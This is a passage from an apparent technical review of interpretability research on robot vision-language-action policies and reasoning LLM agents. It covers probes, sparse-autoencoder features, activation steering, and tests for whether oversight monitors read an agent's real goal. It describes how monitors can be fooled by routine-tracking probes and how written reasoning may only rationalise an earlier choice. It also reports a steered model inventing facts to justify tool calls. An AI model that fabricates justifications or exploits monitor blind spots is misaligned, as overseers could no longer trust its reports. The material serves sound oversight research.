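π0.5, which mostly failed to follow the changed noun in LIBERO-Object, responded to the name here. This supports the explanation that narrow data is at fault. But HY-Embodied and LingBot-VLA hardly responded despite training on the same demonstrations, so varied data alone isn't enough. The test covers one task, and the robot didn't carry out the predicted movements.

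Broad pretraining may help too. In Fang and colleagues' tests on the physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 50% of trials with a cube and 60% with a basketball, although neither object had appeared in its fine-tuning data. But in four of its five failures with the cube, it followed the scene instead of the instruction. All the policies in these tests had been trained for a particular benchmark or laboratory setup, so the results don't show how well a generalist policy would follow a changed noun without such training.

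### What should a monitor decode?

If an overseer treated the output of the probe for the named object as π0.5's goal, they would think the robot was following its instruction even when it was reaching for the ketchup. In the altered trials, the probe would indicate the milk almost every time, but the arm went for the milk in only 13% of them.

Testing a monitor on ordinary runs wouldn't show what it detects. When the ketchup is both the object named in the instruction and the scene's usual target, probes for the named word, the usual task and the object the arm will grasp all give the same answer, so all three look perfect. The monitor needs testing on runs where those answers differ.

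The overseer can already read the instruction as text, but doesn't know which object the arm will reach for. A researcher could train a probe to predict which object the gripper will touch next, and raise an alarm when the prediction differs from the instruction. A probe for the target's position, like the one for MolmoBot, would at least distinguish where the arm is heading from the word in the instruction, provided its training labels came from the robot's actual movements.

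High accuracy wouldn't be enough here either, because in the altered trials a detector that always predicted "the usual object" would be right 86.5% of the time for π0.5 and 98.3% for FastWAM. The probe has to identify the exceptions, and FastWAM produces almost none. π0 on LIBERO-CF's spatial tasks would be a better test, because the gripper touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the original one in 37.1%.

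The labels would also need updating with every action chunk. *Sight* (2026) describes policies that approach different objects in successive chunks, and two-armed robots that can use the wrong arm even when they choose the right object. A monitor for a two-armed robot would have to predict the arm as well as the object.

No published study appears to have tested a probe for the object a robot is about to grasp on runs where that object differs from the one named in the instruction. The closest work is *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026). It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers looked for features that match the robot's next action, such as moving in a certain direction or closing the gripper. They kept a feature's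 label only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new runs.

Such features can help distinguish failures that look alike from outside. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, the robot may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. When the "about to close" feature is active but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy decided to close too early.

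They also forced individual features to stay strongly active while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the direction the feature was named for in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion features, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, it had the opposite effect. The feature for movement in the positive x direction predicted that movement correctly in ordinary runs, but forcing it reduced such movements from 36% of steps to 6%. Forcing random features gave 48%.

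## How can one tell whether an internal reading causes the action?

The π0.5 feature that Ahmed and colleagues tested predicted a movement well, but forcing the feature on made that movement rarer, which only this edit revealed. The result of an edit is harder to interpret in a robot than in a language model because every action changes what the policy observes next.

### Why one changed command proves little

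A researcher who patches a language model can often judge the edit from a single word, such as "Paris" in place of "Rome", but a single motor command rarely has such a clear meaning. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, point out that a policy produces a meaningful outcome only after many correct steps, and that a changed command may be noise.

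The effect of a command also depends on the physical situation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the robot and its surroundings as a controlled system:

$$\dot{x} = f_0(x) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,u_i, \qquad o = h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the physical state, $u_i$ are the commands and $o$ is what the policy observes. The term $f_0$ describes what happens without any command, such as a dropped mug falling, and $f_i(x)$ is the effect of command $i$ in state $x$. A command to move down lowers a gripper in free air, but presses it against the table if it is already touching the table.

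Feedback can hide an edit or magnify it. Suppose a policy closes a fraction $k$ of the remaining distance to its target $g$ at each step, and a researcher adds a push $b_n$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + k\,(g - x_n) + b_n$$

With $k = \tfrac13$, a single push of 9 mm leaves the arm 9 mm off course, then 6, then 4, and it still reaches the mug. If the researcher repeats the push at every step, the first command changes by the same amount, but the arm settles $b/k = 27$ mm from the target and probably misses the handle.

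Researchers therefore have to judge edits over many whole rollouts. With 50 rollouts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 10. The timing of an edit also matters. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) note that the eventual grasp may not be readable early in a run, and that a later edit cannot undo a choice the robot has already carried out.

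### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang ran more than 420,000 rollouts for *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, covering five VLAs and one policy without language. In their main experiment, they recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of task A. They then placed the policy in the scene for task B and overwrote its live activations with the recorded ones throughout the run:

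$$H_t^{B,\ell} \leftarrow H_t^{A,\ell}$$

In π0.5, they did this at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that holds part of the action chunk.

To decide which task the arm was following, they compared the direction of its actions with those from ordinary runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos\!\left(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{A}\right) - \cos\!\left(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{B}\right)$$

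The cosine is 1 for actions in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A difference of 0.05 or less counts as a tie. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the action is closer to A.

| Policy | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties included | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
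| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (based on gripper velocity) | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% (no ties) | 0% |

The figure for π0.5 covers 1,968 episodes and hardly depends on ties. For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so its nearly perfect score covers only the other 40%.

An override rate near 50% can occur even when the arm doesn't follow task A, because a movement unrelated to both tasks is about equally likely to be closer to either one. When Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, its actions resembled neither task, but the override rate was still 45.5% over 200 episodes. GR00T's 57.0% is therefore weak evidence of an override, although its rate reached 85.6% on one group of tasks. SmolVLA's 52.1% comes from classifying whole episodes and combines 78.6% for injections into the action expert with 25.6% for injections into the vision-language model.

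A drop in success is poor evidence of what a signal does, because the random vectors cut π0.5's success from 95% to 30% on one group of tasks and from 92% to zero on another without making it do task A.

The 99.6% is less surprising than it looks. Only the output stage comes after the last layer, so overwriting the last two layers almost replays the recorded commands. If the recorded run moved from noise $\varepsilon$ to action $a$, its velocity steps add up to $a - \varepsilon$. Applying the same steps to new noise $\varepsilon'$ gives

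$$\varepsilon' + (a - \varepsilon) = a + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$$

The live camera images no longer affect the result. When Grant and colleagues reused the recorded noise in a simulated check, the output matched the recorded action exactly. Their main simulated runs used new noise. In two test draws, new noise produced errors two to four times the size of the action, so the arm followed task A's path only roughly.

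A weaker injection is more informative, because the live activations still contribute. In one test, a mixture of one quarter recorded and three quarters live activations made the arm follow task A in 4 of 35 episodes, while an equal mixture did so in 34 of 35. The equal mixture also matched task A's actions more closely than a full overwrite did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.55. The live half probably let the policy correct for the mismatched noise.

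Grant and colleagues repeated the full overwrite on a physical UR10e arm, this time reusing the recorded noise. When they injected a block-stacking run while the robot was supposed to put a plush toy in a bowl, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected the toy run during the block-stacking task, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first and changed course only after failing to grasp it. The arm never switched tasks without an injection, and switched once in 48 trials with random vectors.

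They then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and either closed on nothing or picked up whichever block was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The overwrite can't establish this, because recorded commands lead to the recorded position whatever the policy has learned. Without an injection, the same policy reached for the moved object. The experiment does show that the last two layers contain the command in almost finished form.

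Another of their experiments gives better evidence of what π0.5 uses. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to the activations at the instruction's positions in layer 2 of the vision-language model. This direction was the average difference between activations for the real instruction and for the filler. All later layers then ran normally on the live images.

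| Input or edit | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This direction evidently supplies the goal. Similar edits worked in three other VLAs, though SmolVLA needed a different vector at each position. The edits failed in OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues didn't test whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

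A classifier could also identify the goal from the last layer of π0.5's action expert, telling four tasks apart with 72% accuracy. Copying the 20 most informative dimensions from one task's run into another's had little effect, and in three of five task pairs the robot still completed its original task every time. When all 1,024 dimensions were copied, the robot never completed its original task in four of the five pairs.

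### Belief, goal or command?

An edit may change behaviour in an unexpected direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the MolmoBot study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports this for edits to the robot's wrist angle.

The researchers turned the wrist joint through its whole range and recorded the action expert's activations at layer 9. The activations traced an open arc, so no single steering vector could advance the angle at every position. They trained a small network to map the activations onto a circle, moved a point around the circle by a chosen angle, and mapped the result back. They then added the resulting change to the activations while the policy was running.

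For each degree they wrote in, the policy's next commands turned the wrist about a third of a degree the opposite way. When they kept the edit in place for several chunks, the wrist ended up rotated against it by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle. The edit had changed the policy's estimate of where the wrist was, so the policy corrected an error that didn't exist. Similarly, a thermostat lets the room get colder if someone warms its sensor.

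The feedback loop from before reproduces this if the policy acts on a false position $x_n + \delta$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + k\,\big(g - (x_n + \delta)\big)$$

The first response is $-k\delta$. The wrist then keeps turning until $x + \delta = g$, which leaves it off target by the full written angle in the opposite direction. For $k = \tfrac13$, the loop gives these results for edits to a belief, a goal and a command:

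| Edit | First response | Final shift if the edit stays |
|---|---|---|
| Believed angle, +30° | −10° | −30° |
| Goal angle, +30° | +10° | +30° |
| Command, +10° at every step | +10° | +30° |

The loop explains the direction and rough size of the response, but not its speed. The researchers held their edits for four chunks, after which the loop predicts a shift of only 0.8 times the written angle. The real policy may have corrected faster than its first response suggests, or the edit may have changed something besides the angle.

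In this loop, a changed goal and a steady shift in the command look the same. Moving the object can distinguish them. If an edit sets the goal "pick up the toy", the arm should follow the toy when it moves, whereas a replayed command should send the arm to where the toy was. The overwrite on the UR10e behaved like a change of command. The direction that replaced the missing instruction in π0.5 would be worth testing the same way.

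For MolmoBot's gripper, the researchers started from the output. At each of 1,666 moments from recorded runs, they used gradients to search for a vector $\delta$ to add at layer 32 of the action expert. In simplified form, the search minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = w_g\,(\text{gripper error})^2 + w_a\,(\text{arm movement})^2 + w_s\,(\text{jerkiness})^2 + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

This method finds a small vector that makes an open gripper close, or a closed one open, while the arm stays still. About 70% of the variation among these vectors lay along one direction. That direction alone could reverse the gripper command, but it also disturbed the arm's joints.

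Because the search optimised these vectors to reverse the command, their success doesn't show that the policy normally uses the same pathway. Their direction is more informative. At layer 32, they pointed from the activations for an open gripper towards those for a closed one, or the reverse, so the search had recovered a difference that exists in ordinary runs. At layer 9, the vectors could also reverse the command, but they didn't point from one group to the other, so they may work through a pathway that the policy doesn't normally use. The researchers only decoded the edited gripper commands and didn't have the robot carry them out, so they don't know whether the policy would undo the edited commands at the next chunk.

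Compensation could also explain Ahmed and colleagues' odd result. If their feature tracks a movement already under way, forcing it on might make π0.5 compensate for a movement that isn't happening. Without a test like the one on the wrist, this is only a guess.

### Probes that face unexpected events

Robot tasks follow a routine, so a probe can score well by learning the routine instead of what it was meant to detect. The Goodfire researchers trained a probe to detect whether MolmoBot's gripper was touching the target. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer. But contact usually comes late in a run and with the gripper closed, so the probe might have been detecting the stage of the run or the closed gripper instead.

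To check, they paused simulated runs, held the arm still and moved the object in steps of 1 cm. They either pushed it into an open gripper before the robot would have touched it or pulled it out of a grasp. The probe was trained only on ordinary runs, but it still detected contact well above chance. Forcing the gripper closed during the early touches didn't make the probe less successful, so it was detecting more than a closed gripper.

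A second probe, in the action expert, identified whether the robot was reaching, grasping, transporting or placing. Its accuracy averaged 92% across the four phases, compared with 25% for guessing. MolmoBot normally receives the current camera frame and one from eight steps earlier. When the researchers supplied the current frame twice, so that nothing appeared to move, the probe often classified a reach as a grasp. They suggest that the arm in the training demonstrations usually stops when the gripper closes, so the policy treats stillness as a sign of grasping.

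The policy made the same mistake as the probe. During reaches, the share of commands that closed the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. During placing, it fell by 68 points, so the gripper tended to open too early. For reaches, the probe misread the robot's real situation but correctly predicted what the policy would do next. Such a probe is therefore useful for predicting actions but unreliable for tracking the task's progress during a pause.

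### Features that memorise, and edits that break the policy

Probes find only what a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this by learning their own features. An SAE encodes an activation vector $h$ as a code $z$, then decodes $z$ into an approximate copy of $h$.

Some features an SAE finds apply only to particular training episodes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) separate these from general features by measuring how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it activates. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics. A general feature might be active during every grasp, while a memorised one might appear only with one object or during a short stretch of one trajectory.

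Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets favour general features. Knowledge insulation, a training technique that shields the vision-language model from changes driven by the action expert, also favours general features. They also steered robots with SAE features, which shows that the features can influence behaviour. But a memorised feature could influence behaviour in the scene it came from and still be useless as a monitor anywhere else.

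Editing SAE features involves putting the SAE's decoded copy of the activations back into the network, which can break the policy even when the researcher changes nothing. Jin and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 16 of OpenVLA whose copies captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with these copies cut success on LIBERO from 68% to zero. The same procedure left π0.5 with at least 95% success at every layer they tested.

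An error of 0.1% of the variance is still about 3% of the activations' typical spread, which can matter in a sensitive direction. Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to OpenVLA's action tokens, because a small error can shift a token to another bin and the errors build up over seven tokens and many steps. The policy typically ended up producing commands near zero. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy kept producing the same commands.

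A similar failure occurred in π0.5 when Grant and colleagues averaged the activations for the 50 future commands before encoding them with the SAE. Success fell from 90% to 3%, although the SAE's copies still explained more than 95% of the variance in the averaged activations. Averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

Adding only the change that an edit makes avoids most of this damage:

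$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

Here $z'$ is the edited code. If $z' = z$, the activations stay exactly as they were, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit.

Jin and colleagues used this method to switch off single features. To choose them, they found the moments when the gripper's path changed course and grouped similar moments within each task, such as approaches or releases. They then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. For comparison, they also chose features that were strongly active near the events, features that were strongly active throughout the task, and random ones. The table shows average success after they switched off one feature at a time:

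| Feature switched off | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | π0.5 action expert, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Changes at events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Strongly active near events | 63.8% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| Strongly active throughout | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features that changed at events mattered most. In π0.5's action expert, switching off almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot from working, which shows that the policy depends on these features but gives little information about what each one means. Switching off features chosen for one task also damaged performance on other tasks about as much.

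Turning a feature up can be more informative. In two tasks that involve placing a bowl, amplifying one feature in each by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and the robot succeeded in every trial. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking by events wasn't needed to find it. On a physical robot told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features at the action expert's last layer moved the gripper farther from the named chips but didn't reliably control which chips the robot approached.

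### Steering a probe's reading

Buurmeijer and colleagues turned probes directly into controllers for π0.5. Their linear probe reads a quantity $\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$ from the average activation $x$ at one layer. If the reading exceeds a limit $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back:

$$u = \left(\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi}\right)\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

This guarantees that the reading respects the limit, but not that the robot does. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore ran whole rollouts, 100 for the wine bottle in simulation and 50 for each of the other tasks on a physical robot. They compared the controller with a reworded instruction and with the value-vector method of Häon and colleagues:

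| Preferred choice | Unedited policy | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are some of the best results for changing a robot's choice by editing its activations, but the main comparisons don't include a random vector of the same size. This matters most for the banana and the fork, because the unedited policy was almost evenly split and many kinds of edit might have made it favor one option. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes on unedited rollouts from the same tasks, so the results don't show whether the directions would work in another kitchen.

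A monitor can enforce some limits without using the activations. When Buurmeijer and colleagues restricted how high the robot could lift an object, clipping its commands also worked well. Clipping can't select an object or a grasp, so editing the activations is more useful for those choices.

### Four tests for a monitor's signal

Suppose an overseer wants a signal that shows whether a robot is about to pick up the mug. It should pass four tests, which become more expensive as they go on:

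1. **The signal is readable in new situations.** A probe trained on the policy's own actions should also work on scenes and objects it has not encountered. A memorised feature should fail here.

2. **It beats a baseline that has only the inputs.** The baseline should receive the camera images, the joint readings and the instruction, and be at least as powerful as the probe. MolmoBot's contact signal might not pass, because contact is already readable from the wrist camera's image patches after the first layer. A separate camera classifier might detect it just as well.

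3. **It survives events that break the routine.** Researchers can move the mug, pause the arm, or name a different object in the instruction. The last of these would expose a probe that reads the word "mug" while the arm goes to the bowl.

4. **Editing it changes the action as predicted.** Researchers should say beforehand whether they expect the edit to change a belief, a goal or a command, since a belief edit should push the arm the opposite way. They should run whole rollouts from the same starting states and compare the edit with random vectors of equal size, which often redirected the Sokoban agent too. Moving the mug during the edit would show whether the arm follows it or goes to a fixed position.

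No signal from a robot policy appears to have passed all four tests. The MolmoBot contact probe has the best evidence on the third, but the researchers didn't edit the contact signal. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller does well on much of the fourth, but they didn't test its probes on unexpected events or against an input-only baseline.

An alarm can be useful without passing the fourth test, as long as it keeps predicting the robot's behaviour. But if the policy doesn't use the signal, further training could change the behaviour without changing the signal, so the overseer would need to repeat the first three tests after every update.

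## When an agent reasons in words first, has it already chosen its action?

Some agents write out their reasoning before they act. A software agent may write hundreds of words about a request before it calls a tool, and some robot policies describe the table and the next movement before they produce motor commands. An overseer can read the choice in that text if it forms there, but needs to look inside the network if the choice comes first and the text only justifies it.

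### Signs of a choice before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs of a model's decision just before its reasoning starts. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of the available tools, such as a weather service, and the models had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe on the activations before the first word of reasoning predicted the eventual decision. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

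About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the score dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's first and last readings predicted the same choice for just over 80% of the requests.

Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt, though the prompt can help predict whether the model will call a tool. Some prompts list no tools, which rules out a call. One of the two benchmarks combines a dataset of requests that no available tool fits with a dataset of simple requests that a tool can solve. A probe could do well on that benchmark by detecting whether the tool fits the request, which the model might represent before it chooses an action.

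They also steered the models with the average difference between the early activations for calls and non-calls. They put the share of flipped decisions at 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. The strongest push gave these results, with 100 requests for each figure:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
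| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the direction of the steering vector matters. But the researchers kept adding the steering vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so it may have worked by changing that text. In Qwen3-4B, steering induced tool calls for 62% of the When2Call requests when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered without reasoning. This difference is hard to explain if the reasoning merely followed a choice already made, although the longer text also meant that the vector was added at more positions.

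The written reasoning revealed little about what caused these flips. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it can't play music. With the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified the steered answers and agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call.

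An early choice is easier to establish when a model doesn't reason first. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so its first word shows whether it is calling a tool. They compared coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Copying the layer-24 activations from the end of a "write" prompt into a "discuss" prompt produced a tool call every time.

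Adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt also induced tool calls in long customer-service conversations. It did so in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, while a random vector of the same size induced none. The choice can therefore be located even in a model that writes no reasoning before it acts.

### Choices that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied the same Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. The model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for example to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Before the model began reasoning, a probe for this decision scored 0.664, and a classifier given only the text scored 0.631. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, then it reached 0.976 at the end.

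The final score is weak evidence about when the model chose, because the model has usually written its conclusion by then and the probe may be reading that. The flat stretch is more informative, but with only 196 examples, the probe could have missed a small early signal. The result also depends on the conversation format. These figures come from three-line excerpts. In full conversations, Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal before the reasoning began, beyond what the text alone provided.

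A version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning provided a check on the method. For this version, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text alone, so the probe can detect an early decision when there is one.

The original model's behaviour also suggests that the reasoning matters. Without reasoning, the model spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. Some of this effect, however, comes from the format of the text rather than its content. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, many decisions changed, but replacing the missing text with meaningless filler changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards normal, so the content had a modest effect of its own.

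Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a small grid drawn in text to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

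The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. That falls within the range Scalena and colleagues found when the same model answered questions in text. When the text explicitly announced a move, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Forcing an early answer would therefore reveal the choice sooner than waiting for the announcement.

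Even a strong preference could change. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. The added sentence always switched the model's preference when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and switched it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases overall.

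In this experiment, editing the activations was a far less reliable way to change the action than changing the text. Adding a steering vector at the last twelve words or word fragments of the reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector. Replacing the whole internal state there succeeded in 20.8%.

### The next move and the rest of the route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves in similar grids. It used the agent's activations at three positions, either just before or just after the reasoning. The transformer predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't make a plausible route by extending its own earlier predictions.

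The decoder predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the reasoning, and in 66.5% using those from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations worked better, but accuracy was low. The decoder got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. The accuracy of a separate probe for the contents of the grid also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the wider layout towards the immediate action.

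Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because the whole grid is visible and guessing a step towards the goal would often be right. The researchers argue that if the decoder itself were solving the maze, a larger decoder should do better, and the largest one didn't. But that may be because it was too large for its 3,000 training examples.

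The 66.5% probably understates how much the model has decided. Arghal and colleagues note that once the reasoning is finished, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the activations must lead to a nearly certain answer. The decoder still misses that answer in a third of cases, so it may miss early choices too. Accuracy for longer routes may also be low because the agent chooses one move at a time, and the later moves depend on reasoning it hasn't yet written. In Sokoban, probes for action sequences also did poorly, while probes for the path through each square worked well.

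### Does the text control a robot or a car?

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, using a driving model built at the carmaker Li Auto. In one task, the model navigates underground car parks by describing the signs, stating a decision and then giving a command such as "turn right". When the researchers replaced the reasoning in every test case with the same passage recommending a right turn, the F1 score for the commands fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

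The command clearly depends on the text, but the model may only be copying the decision stated at the end of it. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the model's own description of each scene and reversing only the directions in its decision. The score fell to 16.80%, but a model that copies the stated decision would also fail this test. A more informative test would change the direction of a sign in the description and remove the stated decision.

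The text had less effect on the path itself. In a second task, the model plots five points on the way to a target. An unrelated passage raised the average position error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Reversing the directions raised it to 1.88, but some passages contained few direction words to reverse.

Better evidence comes from a robot arm. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave instructions naming the wrong object to a robot policy that reasons in words. They then replaced its reasoning with the text it writes when given the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. The tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can't tell the goal from the picture.

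Robot policies can also have a nearly complete action before they write anything. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tested this by forcing its policy to act after each step of reasoning and measuring how far that action was from the final one. Even with no reasoning, the action was already relatively close to the final one, probably because the policy started as OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

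### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues also trained models to give the action first and the explanation second. They did this for both driving tasks and for OpenVLA on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks:

| Order | Driving commands, F1 | Driving path, average error | LIBERO-90, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49% | 1.82 m | 62.0% |
| Reason, then act | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 67.1% |
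| Act, then explain | 74.50% | 1.80 m | 69.2% |

Acting first did best throughout, but by small margins. With 900 trials per model on LIBERO-90, a gap of 2.1 points is about one standard error, although the researchers report a standard deviation below half a point. The result without reasoning comes from an earlier publication.

The larger problem is that the models practised different things. For an image $v$, a prompt $p$, a reasoning text $r$ and a decision $d$, training raises one of these two quantities:

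$$\text{reason first: } \log p(d \mid v, p, r) \qquad\quad \text{act first: } \log p(d \mid v, p)$$

During training, $r$ is the reference reasoning from the dataset, which in the car-park task already states the correct decision. A model that reasons first can learn to copy that decision, but when it drives it has to rely on its own flawed text, whereas a model that acts first has to practise finding the answer in the image. The advantage of acting first may come from that practice rather than from avoiding flawed text. The model that acts first also beat the version trained without any reasoning, so learning to write explanations may have improved how it uses images.

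A model trained on an equal mixture of both orders gives a closer comparison, because the same weights produce both. It scored 74.04% when it acted first and 71.71% when it reasoned first. This still doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the model was trained to choose actions both with and without reasoning before them. The quality of the reasoning also matters, since shorter and more focused text raised the reason-first score to 73.85%, slightly above the score without reasoning.

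The mixed model also shows that text can come before an action and hardly affect it. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with blank padding $\tilde r$ and measured the change in the log probability of the correct decision:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v,p,r) - \log p(d \mid v,p,\tilde r)$$

For driving commands, the average was 1.81 in the model trained only to reason first, so the real text made the correct command about six times as likely. In the mixed model it was 0.31, or about 1.4 times as likely, even though that model also wrote its reasoning first. An overseer therefore has to measure the text's influence again after each round of training.

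### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from the choices the researchers studied and the baselines they used:

| Study and choice | Before reasoning | Baseline | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues: call a tool or not | Above 0.90 | No text-only baseline | Close to 1 |
| Mendi and Bent: speak or stay silent | 0.664 | 0.631 from the text | 0.976 |
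| Arghal and colleagues: next of four moves | 41.5% correct | 25% by guessing | 66.5% correct |

Whether a tool fits a request is often obvious from the prompt, which leaves the model little to work out. Finding a way around walls takes more calculation, and deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes subtler judgment, so it makes sense that reasoning changes those decisions more. For the tool-calling prompts, a baseline that predicts the model's choice from the text alone would show how much of the early signal merely reflects how easy the question is. If the probe still did much better than that baseline, the models probably do form a preference before they reason.

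The model and its mode also matter. Probes can read Qwen3-8B's decision at the end of the prompt when it must answer immediately, but they find little sign of one in the short conversations when it can reason first. These results come from different tasks, and in one case from a fine-tuned version, so they don't prove that reasoning delays the choice. Running the same tool-calling requests in both modes, with the same probes and text baseline, would test that directly.

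A model may lean towards a tool call before it writes anything, then choose a different action because of what it writes. Early probes measure that initial leaning, while editing the reasoning text tests how much the choice can still change. None of these studies shows that a choice is generally irreversible before the reasoning begins.

### When the explanation comes after the action

An explanation written after an action can't have influenced that action, though it could affect the next one if the text stays in the model's input. A monitor that checks the reasoning while the model writes it, such as the one in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), therefore needs the reasoning to come before the action.

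An explanation written after the action could still be accurate if the activations that produced the action also shape the text. But the action is already in the model's context, and the model may write a plausible reason for whatever it did. A researcher could test this by replacing the action with a different one before the explanation starts. If the model justifies the substitute just as fluently, its explanations are weak evidence of why it acts.

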